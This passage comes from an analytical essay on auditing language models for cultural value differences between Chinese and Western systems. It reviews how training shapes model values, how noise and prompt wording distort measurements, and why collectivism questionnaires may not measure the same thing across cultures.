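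To check this, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained a Llama model to prefer the supportive answers. Training with DPO, a common method, raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points. Training with PPO, another method, left it almost unchanged because PPO penalises the model for departing far from its original behaviour.

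Human feedback can therefore shape a model's values, but only if the raters see answers that differ in values and the training method lets the model change. It isn't enough that most raters come from individualist societies, as *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* suggests. For the woman with the distant job offer, raters would need to compare an answer that starts from her career with one that starts from her family.

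When the data contain a difference, training can magnify it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on eleven mixtures of these answers, from 0% to 100% for one group. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model typically gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time on the questions covered in training.

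This happened with all five sequences of training methods tested, though much less when the models reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the majority group, but less strongly. If national differences behave like differences between American groups, a slight difference between Chinese and Western training data on family duty could become a larger difference between models.

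A later training stage can preserve or erase what an earlier one taught, so imprinting is not always cumulative. In the same study, another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed an existing lean. DPO on balanced data left most of it in place, and undoing an extreme lean with DPO required training data in which a clear majority of answers opposed it.

### Written principles about autonomy

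Developers' written principles are another possible source of individualism. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* partly attributes Claude's advice to Anthropic's principles of individual autonomy. But the study found almost no difference between Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.017 standard deviations). If principles are responsible, they are probably ones the two companies share.

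Respecting a user's decision is also different from giving individualist advice. The principle applies equally whether the woman decides to stay near her parents or to leave. It concerns who decides, whereas an individualist priority concerns which reasons should count most. Training a model on the principle might still make its advice more individualist, which researchers could test by training one base model with the principle and one without it.

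### Core socialist values and political control

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the core socialist values. The official list of twelve includes harmony as a goal for the nation and freedom as a goal for society. It doesn't rank harmony above freedom or include duty to parents, so a developer could probably comply without changing how a model advises people about careers or marriage.

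The clearest effects of political control should appear in answers about politics. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested this in October 2026 by putting hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). The company counted an answer as leaning pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or favoured government authority.

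Chinese models sometimes criticised the Chinese government, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese government's narratives. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Chinese models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, while language made much less difference to American models.

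The lean also seems hard to remove completely. Ozerov reports that some modified versions of Qwen have less of it, but that the original model's views can still appear. However, running Chinese models as coding agents typically reduced both refusals and endorsements of official positions.

None of this measures whether a model puts harmony before autonomy. A model can repeat the official position on Taiwan and still tell a user to choose her own husband. Political conformity and value priorities overlap where the test counts support for government authority, but deferring to a government is different from deferring to one's parents. The Chinese models tested by Haslett and colleagues rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, so political constraints don't necessarily come with conservative views on private life.

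Researchers could test whether content rules shape value priorities by giving the same Chinese models a value audit. If the rules do, models with a stronger pro-China lean should also give more weight to harmony. Even then, a larger share of Chinese training text could explain both.

### Learning from other models

Developers often train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a practice called *distillation*. Training on the WildChat dataset has a similar effect, because the new model learns to imitate GPT-3.5's neutral manner. When the imitated model comes from another country, the new model may acquire its values as well as its skills.

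Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's opinions by training on its answers, even when the questions have nothing to do with values. They made Llama models lean towards the opinions of one American group or another, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models trained on these answers picked up some of the lean in every comparison. The transfer was weakest in Qwen, but it shows that an American model can pass opinions to a Chinese one through mathematics answers.

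Training on text from other companies' models could contribute to the American lean of Chinese models. How much is unknown, partly because developers rarely disclose how much of this text they use. The researchers also gave their teacher models a lean on purpose, and ordinary models may pass on less.

### Shared data and the assistant's manner

Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons why Ernie, despite its extensive Chinese training data, often does not show Chinese patterns. Its data overlap with the web and technical text that other developers use, and some of that text comes from other models. Developers also train their models towards similar standards of helpfulness and safety, which may hide differences left by pretraining.

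They call one result of this training "Service Persona Camouflage". In their view, human feedback turns a model into a uniformly positive assistant, and this persona covers up any cultural tendencies. Their main evidence is the task on ideal emotions, where the average ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Excited, pleasant feelings | Calm, pleasant feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5, asked in Chinese | 4.36 | 4.83 |
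| Ernie 4.5, asked in English | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o, asked in Chinese | 3.89 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o, asked in English | 4.11 | 4.87 |

Ratings for calm feelings are high everywhere, but GPT-4o rates excited feelings much lower than Ernie does. When the models described their ideal state in their own words, Ernie used an average of 1.88 words for excited feelings and GPT-4o used 0.06. The persona therefore seems much stronger in Ernie than in GPT-4o, and it hasn't made the two models alike.

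Hu and colleagues also tested no base models, so they infer the influence of human feedback instead of observing it. The general idea is still reasonable. DeepSeek's refusal to claim ambitions also looks like an effect of the assistant role, but it set DeepSeek apart from Gemini, which accepted the question's premise. A shared role makes models more similar only if developers train them to play it in the same way.

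Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, provides the before-and-after comparison that the persona claim lacks, though for a different task. Models received short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers, where 1 means that they are equal. This table follows Meta's Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, a post-training process with published intermediate versions:

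| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the variety in the model's predicted answers, especially for non-Western countries, including China. Later training stages changed little, as in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Some of the lost variety was probably noise, because the base model's predictions were more varied than the real answers. But the predicted distributions also moved further from the real ones, which suggests that fine-tuning also removed real differences of opinion.

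When predicting survey answers on whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o chose "never justifiable" for every respondent in every country, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Training a model to give acceptable answers may make it worse at representing people who would answer differently.

The Chinese model in the study, Qwen 3.5 9B, was an exception. Its predictions kept a similar share of the real variety for Western and non-Western countries, with a difference of at most 0.08. That could reflect its training data, but the model was also much smaller than most of the other open models and far less accurate, at 38.4%. Ziaei asked all the questions in English, so the pattern might differ in Chinese.

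## How much of a measured difference is noise?

Noise can easily be as large as the differences that cultural audits report. In one study of twelve models, repeated sampling and small changes to the prompt in 42% of cases moved the answers by more than the models differed from each other. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but a handful of models is still weak evidence about a region, because models from the same country, and even from the same company, can differ so much.

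### Where the variation comes from

A model's answers to the same question vary between runs. Some variation remains even at temperature zero because providers process requests in batches on varying hardware, which slightly changes the probability of each token (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), Libovický found that how closely a model's answers appear to match people's depends on whether the model samples randomly or always takes the most likely token, and on whether it is asked to reason before answering. He recommends asking for reasoning and sampling dozens of answers per question.

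Prompt wording affects scores more on some tasks than on others. *Knowing But Not Doing* used five versions of each prompt. The standard deviation of the scores was 9.3% of their mean for the PVQ-40 questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. A standard deviation of 9.3% is about 0.37 points for a value with an average rating of 4.

The order of the options can affect answers more than the wording of the prompt. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing the prompt changed most outcomes very little, but reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Liu, Xu and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of survey answers, found that reversing the options usually reversed the direction of the measured change in values. Good study design can control for most of this effect. In *CCD-Bench*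 (Rahman and Salam, 2025), 17 models chose among ten pieces of advice on each of 2,182 dilemmas. Each type of advice appeared equally often in every position, so a preference for the first position couldn't favour any type overall.

Refusals are different because they change which models an audit can compare, and leaving out models that refuse may remove specifically the cautious ones.

Finally, the model itself may change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, and tracked the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and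 none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Many Chinese models are open-weight and available from several providers, so a change detected in an audit could come from new hardware and leave the model's values untouched. But sometimes behaviour shifts a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

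### Three tests of survey results

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models: that results stay stable when only the format changes, that results on some issues predict results on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. The five models it tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, so none was Chinese.

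One study tested the stability of models' answers with 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options and asked for either an option's number or its full text. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a point on the original scale. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

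This format effect is a serious problem for audits that compare models with people, who answered in only one format, but it is less serious for comparisons between models. If reversing the answers raises every model's score by 0.15, the gap between a Chinese and a Western model stays the same as long as both received the same format. Only the part of the effect that varies between models distorts the comparison.

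The models also judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The preference between individualist and collectivist letters changed significantly with the number of points on the rating scale and with whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons, or for separate ratings instead of a comparison, had no significant effect on this preference, although both affected preferences between some other pairs of tones. Khan and colleagues treat the three roles as interchangeable. This is debatable, because a hiring manager and a career coach may want different things from a letter.

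For the test of prediction, each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 13 countries. The researchers grouped all 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced similar groups. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance. Real countries' scores gave the same result, so this isn't a defect of the models. It does mean a model with China's individualism score may not resemble China in other ways.

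In the steering test, the models answered the opinion questions as if they were people from 15 countries, none of which was China. With a standard persona prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people from different countries. With an optimised prompt that included examples, the ratio fell to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it.

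The first ratio is hard to believe. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 per question, a ratio of 6.14 means the models differ from the countries by about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that answered at random would be closer than that, so there may be an error in the calculation.

The second ratio is plausible but probably somewhat inflated, assuming the human figures are national averages. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question. A model has to choose 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so its closest possible answer to the first country's average is 0.12 away, while the second country's average is only 0.10 away. Even a model that steers perfectly could therefore do worse than the neighbouring country.

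### What happens when a model can express indifference

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding about GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

Khan and colleagues compared every pair of the same eleven countries in both directions, with two response scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so every country got the same score.

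This doesn't prove that the original preferences were meaningless, because a model may have learned to state that all lives are equal and still favor some over others when it has to act. But here the model stopped expressing its preferences as soon as it had the option.

The same could happen with autonomy and harmony. If a Chinese model picks harmony in 60% of forced choices but picks "it depends on the family" whenever that option is available, the audit should report both results. The second may better predict the advice the model would give the woman with the distant job offer.

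### The noise-to-signal ratio

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compared noise directly with the differences between models. The researchers asked twelve models the ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They wrote the instructions in 30 ways, with ten wordings in each of three tones (standard, friendly and combative). A friendly prompt might read "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", while a combative one tells the model to be direct.

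For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers to one fixed prompt over ten runs.
- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 variants.
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question.

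The Autonomy Index scores answers to a question about which qualities, such as independence or obedience, children should learn at home. For the Chinese model Yi-6B, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.42, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.18 and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is 0.36, so the ratio is (0.42 + 0.18)/0.36, or about 1.7. A single answer can't reliably show whether Yi-6B typically scores above or below the average model on autonomy.

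The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the researchers could calculate it. The highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT-7B on abortion. The researchers could not calculate it in the other three cases because Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any of the 30 variants, and AceGPT never answered the one on national pride. Neither model therefore has a position on the map.

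Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately pessimistic. If they are independent, their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$, which is smaller than their sum. Recalculating the published figures this way still leaves about 37 of the 117 cases, nearly a third, above 1.

The questions closest to autonomy and relational values were more reliable than most. The Autonomy Index had the lowest median ratio, 0.00, because many models gave the same answer every time, and respect for authority had the second lowest, 0.42. The abortion question was the least reliable, with a median of 1.38.

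Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. This shared shift would cancel out in a comparison between models, but the large differences in their sensitivity to tone would not.

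### Small models, a shifting signal and averaging

Nine of the twelve models, including every Chinese one, have eight billion parameters or fewer, so the results may exaggerate the noise in the models that most people use. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, exceeded the threshold in 9 of 30 cases, compared with 40 of 87 for the nine small models. However, GPT-4o accounted for six of those 9 cases, so large models aren't necessarily stable. Claude's figures are too low because the study counts its sampling noise as zero.

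Another weakness is that the "signal" depends on which models are in the study. Adding a few outlying models would increase $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ and make every other model look more reliable, without changing any of their answers. The label "culture" is also misleading, since the spread between models includes differences in size and training that are unrelated to culture. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that an answer is culturally meaningful, as Nguyen and Ahmad recognise. It also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are stable. On homosexuality, Claude changed its answer for 25 of the 29 other prompts but had a ratio of only 0.57, because answers to this question varied so much between models.

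The most important objection is that the ratio describes a single answer, while careful audits average over many. If an auditor averages Yi-6B's Autonomy Index over 30 independent prompts, the noise falls from about 0.46 to 0.46/√30, or about 0.08. The ratio becomes 0.23, which is good enough for most comparisons. Real prompts aren't fully independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

Averaging removes noise only from the factors that the auditor varies. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the questions and the order of the answers fixed and asked everything in English. They did reword one question, asking about "the role of God" to avoid refusals by AceGPT. The median ratio for that question was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the survey's original wording.

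Results look too precise when their standard errors ignore the choice of prompt and judge model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that such standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as it appeared. Collecting more data with the same prompt makes the understatement worse, because the reported error shrinks while the error from the prompt remains.

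### Noise makes a model look less like everyone

Noise also lowers a model's apparent similarity to people. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked three Google and three OpenAI models to imagine interviews with ten citizens about topics from the World Values Survey, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They measured self-consistency as the correlation between a model's repeated results on the same topics. Resampling the human survey data gave equivalent correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. The models scored lower, especially outside English.

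This comparison is a little unfair because the models were given varied wordings, while the people all answered the same ones. More importantly, a model's consistency predicted its similarity to a population better than its ability in the language did.

Inconsistent answers lower the measured correlation between a model's opinions and a country's. By a standard formula, if the underlying correlation is $r$ and the model's consistency is $\rho$, the observed correlation is about $r\sqrt{\rho}$. Suppose that $r$ is 0.6 for Chinese people in both languages, and that the model's consistency is 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Chinese. The observed correlation is then 0.54 in English and 0.38 in Chinese. The model appears less similar to Chinese people when it answers in Chinese, although only its consistency has changed. Rystrøm and colleagues didn't test Chinese, but the same problem could affect any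 audit that compares similarity across languages.

### Two Qwen models can differ more than Qwen and GPT

Some differences between models are perfectly stable and still have nothing to do with region. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are far apart. The version with three billion parameters is at (1.81, 3.96) and the one with seven billion is at (3.38, −0.60), so the distance between them is

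$$\sqrt{(3.38-1.81)^2+(-0.60-3.96)^2}\approx 4.8$$

GPT-4o, at (3.66, 0.18), is 0.5 units from the Chinese model Yi-6B, at (3.28, 0.53), but about 3.1 units from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An auditor who chose GPT-4o to represent the United States would find almost no difference from China if the Chinese model were Yi-6B, but a large one if it were Qwen2.5-3B.

More prompts wouldn't solve this. Qwen2.5-3B is one of the two steadiest models in the study, and on nine of the ten questions it gave the same answer to every prompt variant it answered. The gap between it and the larger Qwen model is a real difference between the two products.

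Rahman and Salam also found that the models' choices clustered by developer lineage rather than geography. All 17 models chose the advice written for Nordic Europe most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

### Why thousands of runs can still be a sample of two

An auditor who runs Ernie 4.5 and GPT-4o a thousand times each can count every run as an observation when testing whether those two models give different advice. For a claim about Chinese and American models in general, however, the sample is only one model from each country. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about psychology experiments, where treating a model's repeated answers as separate participants inflates the sample size.

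With $m$ models per region and $n$ runs of each, the variance of the measured gap between regions is

$$\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation between models from the same region and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between runs of one model. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_M$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_R$ is 1. With one model per region and 1,000 runs of each, the standard error of the gap is 0.71. An analysis that treats all the runs as independent would report 0.04. Ten models per region with only 20 runs each would bring the true standard error down to 0.24, with a fifth as many runs.

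Large studies make this mistake too. Haslett and colleagues treat every pairing of a respondent with a model as a separate observation, so a difference of 0.008 by model origin can have a $p$-value of about $5\times10^{-13}$. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* checks that its result holds when 837 replies are grouped by prompt and country, but the replies still come from only three models.

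Even the number of models can be too generous. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent judges was then

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared providers and architectures make models' errors more similar, but that large, accurate models also make similar errors when they share neither. These findings concern mistakes, and the correlation for value priorities may differ. A reasonable first step is to count companies instead of models.

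A model-level analysis could go like this:

1. Give every model the same questions, wordings, option orders and formats, and record the date and exact version.
2. Compare two batches of answers from the same model. Kaplan calls this a *null test*, and any difference it finds is noise.
3. Average each model's answers into one score, then average the models from each company. Report refusals separately.
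4. Compare the companies' scores by region. One way is to count how many ways of reassigning the region labels would produce a gap at least as large.

Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates provide an example. Averaging them by company gives:

| Company | Origin | Models | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | 3 | 2.64 | 2.38 |
| 01.AI | China | 1 | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Google | US | 1 | 0.88 | 2.11 |
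| Anthropic | US | 1 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI | US | 2 | 4.86 | −0.77 |
| Microsoft | US | 1 | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral | France | 1 | 3.66 | −1.51 |

The Chinese group is 2.2 units more secular-rational than the Western one if each model counts equally, and 1.6 units if each company does. Of the 21 ways to split the seven companies into groups of two and five, two give a gap of at least 1.6, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. For self-expression, the direction of the difference depends on the method. Western models score 0.29 higher when each model counts equally, but Chinese models score 0.22 higher when each company does.

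The same test weakens the best evidence for a regional split. In *LLM-GLOBE*, the Chinese models' higher scores on loyalty to family and organisation had a 1 in 70 chance of arising by luck when we counted all eight models separately. But those models came from only three companies per country, and the chance of all three Chinese companies scoring above the other three by luck is 1 in 20. With two companies per country it would be 1 in 6, and with one it would be 1 in 2, however many times the auditor ran each model.

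## Do the same words and scales measure the same values across cultures?

The same words and scales often don't measure the same values across cultures, even when all the respondents are people. Averaging over many prompts and models makes a score stable, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving language models human psychological tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

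The questions in an audit of autonomy and harmony have to measure the same values in Chinese as in English, and in models as in people.

### What makes two scores comparable

Psychologists often describe a respondent's answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is how much the respondent really values, say, harmony. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer rises when $\xi$ rises by one, the *intercept* $\alpha_i$ is the starting level of the answers, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. *Measurement invariance* means that respondents with the same $\xi$ give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

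1. **Same structure.** The same items belong together in both groups. If honouring parents goes with harmony in one country and with religion in the other, there is no common harmony score to compare.
2. **Same loadings.** An item responds equally strongly to the value in both groups. Researchers can then compare, for example, how closely the value is related to age.
3. **Same intercepts.** Respondents who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average. Only now can researchers compare the groups' averages.

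Here is an invented item about harmony, with an English version and two possible Chinese versions:

| Version | Intercept | Loading | Answer if $\xi=4$ | Answer if $\xi=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Chinese, higher intercept | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Chinese, lower loading | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The higher intercept makes Chinese speakers appear to value harmony 0.8 points more than English speakers who value it equally. The lower loading can reverse the order of the groups. For example, Chinese speakers with a true value of 5 would answer 5.5, while English speakers with a true value of 4.6 would answer 5.6.

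Centring removes a shift only if all the items share it. Suppose a questionnaire covers three values with one item each, and only the harmony item's intercept is 0.8 too high. The respondent's average rises by 0.27, so the centred harmony score is still 0.53 too high. The gap between autonomy and harmony is wrong by the full 0.8. The claim that Chinese models favour harmony *more than Western models do* therefore needs the third step, or something close to it.

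### Collectivism scales that found no difference

Cross-cultural psychologists have long expected East Asians to score higher than North Americans on collectivism, but their questionnaires have mostly not shown this. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference between East Asia and the West. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes the scales as no better than a coin flip at detecting the expected differences.

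The number may come from *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002), which counted 76 comparisons of subscales, not 76 studies. The difference went in the expected direction in 42 of them and the other way in 34. Chance alone would give 38 in each direction. The comparisons covered 21 different measures, so one bad questionnaire can't explain the result.

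Either the scales or the expectation must be wrong, and Heine and colleagues blamed the scales. They asked 14 specialists on Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 items from a popular scale was more typical of Japanese people or North Americans. The specialists had spent an average of more than 23 years in each place, and on every item their answers leaned in the expected direction.

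Their explanation is the *reference group effect*, in which people rate themselves against those around them. For example, a 5'9" man living where the average man is 5'8" may agree more strongly with "I am tall" than a 5'11" man living where the average is 6'0". Similarly, a Japanese respondent who strongly agrees that she is independent may be using a lower standard of independence than a Canadian who gives the same answer.

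To test this, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered the same items in a standard version and in versions starting "Compared to most Japanese" and "Compared to most North Americans". The expected cultural differences were larger when the items named a comparison group. In a further study, people from different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country differed more in collectivism than people from different countries did. This also fits the explanation, since people living in the same country have similar people to compare themselves with.

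*Response style* is another possible cause. In some cultures people tend to agree with more statements, including contradictory ones, and in some they tend to answer closer to the middle of the scale.

### Warmth towards everyone and duties to a few

Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both explanations, but they think the main fault is in the concept. In their view, the older scales mix two kinds of collectivism. One is general warmth towards people, measured by items such as "To me, pleasure is spending time with others". The other is duty to the people one is closest to, such as looking after elderly parents in the family home. They call the second kind *responsibilism* and built a scale to measure it alone.

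According to ResponseSource's press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, researchers tested a new collectivism scale on 12,247 people in 100 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The scores overlapped little with those from eight of the most cited collectivism scales. They were also better than the older scales at predicting how many people live alone, whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers, and whether people expect someone to lie in court for a friend.

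Two items show how far the older idea of collectivism can mislead. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, reports the average agreement in each country, on a scale from 1 to 7, next to what most cultural psychologists predicted:

| Statement | China | United States | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Winning is everything" | 3.5 | 2.3 | Higher in the United States |
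| "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments" | 3.7 | 4.6 | Higher in China |

Heine and colleagues might reply that the experts are right and the ratings are wrong, because Chinese respondents compare themselves with other Chinese people. But this reference group effect would have to be strong enough to reverse these differences, and it should also have hidden the differences in duty. It may have hidden those less because the duty items are more concrete. A statement about where ageing parents should live leaves respondents less room to apply their own standard than one about how much relationships matter.

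Preferring a scale because it puts countries in the expected order may be circular. The real-world behaviours are a more independent check, though an imperfect one, since living alone also depends on income and housing. Downes (2026), commenting on *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships*, the paper that introduced the scale, also objects to the paper's loaded terminology. The researchers call the other kind of collectivism "warm fuzzy", which does make it sound less serious.

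Other researchers think the expectation itself was wrong. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues re-examined Hofstede's scores and built the 102-country index that puts Japan and the United States almost level. Vignoles says in Harris's article that Japanese psychologists have called the image of a collectivist Japan a stereotype since the late 1990s. The two findings can both be true, because the measures differ and a result for Japan may not hold for China. East Asia doesn't score highest even on the responsibilism scale, so an auditor looking for the sharpest contrast with American views on family duty might do better to choose India or Nigeria than China.

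### A warm answer is not a Chinese priority

Suppose the woman with the distant job offer asks a chatbot for advice, and it replies that her parents obviously love her and that she should take the job and call them every Sunday. The reply is warm about relationships, but it doesn't treat care for her parents as a duty that could override her plans. An auditor using the older idea of collectivism might score it fairly high on collectivism. If Talhelm and colleagues are right, such warmth is more typical of Americans than of Chinese people. Developers also train chatbots to display it, wherever the developers are based.

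The distinction between duty and warmth makes sense of an odd result in *LLM-GLOBE*. The Chinese models scored higher on loyalty to family and organisation, but the American models scored much higher on caring for others. This is roughly what we would expect if duty and warmth are separate, though the results seem to conflict if both count as relational values. The survey by Haslett and colleagues also fits, since American respondents rated its care items highly.

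The distinction also weakens some evidence against a regional split. Tang and colleagues found no such split, but they used one of the older scales, on which people in East Asia and the West don't reliably differ either. A Chinese model that copied Chinese respondents perfectly could therefore have produced the same result.

The responsibilism scale appeared in September 2026, too late for these audits to use. Giving it to Chinese and American models, in both Chinese and English, would take few resources and be more informative than repeating the audits with the older scales.

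### Models have response styles too

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that response style accounts for most of the differences between models on a personality questionnaire. They gave 56 models 300 items, some of which were reversed. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who picks high numbers whatever the item says agrees with both.

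Among nearly 21,000 people, average answers to the normal and reversed neuroticism items had a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the stable differences that comes from response style is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. The other four personality traits gave similar results. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so this isn't simply the agreeableness of chatbots. The bias was about half as large in commercial models as in open ones, but still larger than in the average human respondent.

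Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not values. Their result is also less of a problem for value priorities than for raw scores. If a model adds 0.5 to every answer, centring removes it, and the gap between autonomy and harmony is the same either way.

This stops working if the questionnaire reverses items for only one of the values. Suppose all the autonomy items are normal and half the harmony items are reversed. The model's habit of rating items too high raises its autonomy score by 0.5, but the effects on the normal and reversed harmony items cancel out. The model then appears to favour autonomy by 0.5 points more than it does. Auditors should use the same proportion of reversed items for every value they compare.

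Response style can also make a bad scale look good. Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer its items. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, which most psychologists would take as a sign of a coherent trait, but fell to almost zero on balanced instruments. Every portrait in the PVQ-40 describes someone who holds the value in question, so we would learn very little about a model from a high alpha there.

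### Whom would a model compare itself with?

A model has no peers to compare itself with, so the reference group effect could influence its answers only indirectly. When Chinese writers call someone independent, they judge by Chinese standards, and a model learns the word from such texts. A model told to answer as an average Chinese person may also imitate the way Chinese people compare themselves with each other when they fill in questionnaires. An auditor could test this by repeating the experiment with the three versions of each item. If adding "Compared to most Americans" changes a model's answers in Chinese but not in English, the model probably applies a different standard in each language.

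The reference-group effect influences any audit that compares a model with people, even if the model has no reference group of its own, because the people's answers already contain it. In Schwartz's data, for example, Chinese samples endorsed the mastery values, which include "independent" and "choosing own goals", more than any other culture did, as Heine and colleagues point out. A model that rated independence very highly would match the Chinese respondents on those items, even though most readers would call it Western.

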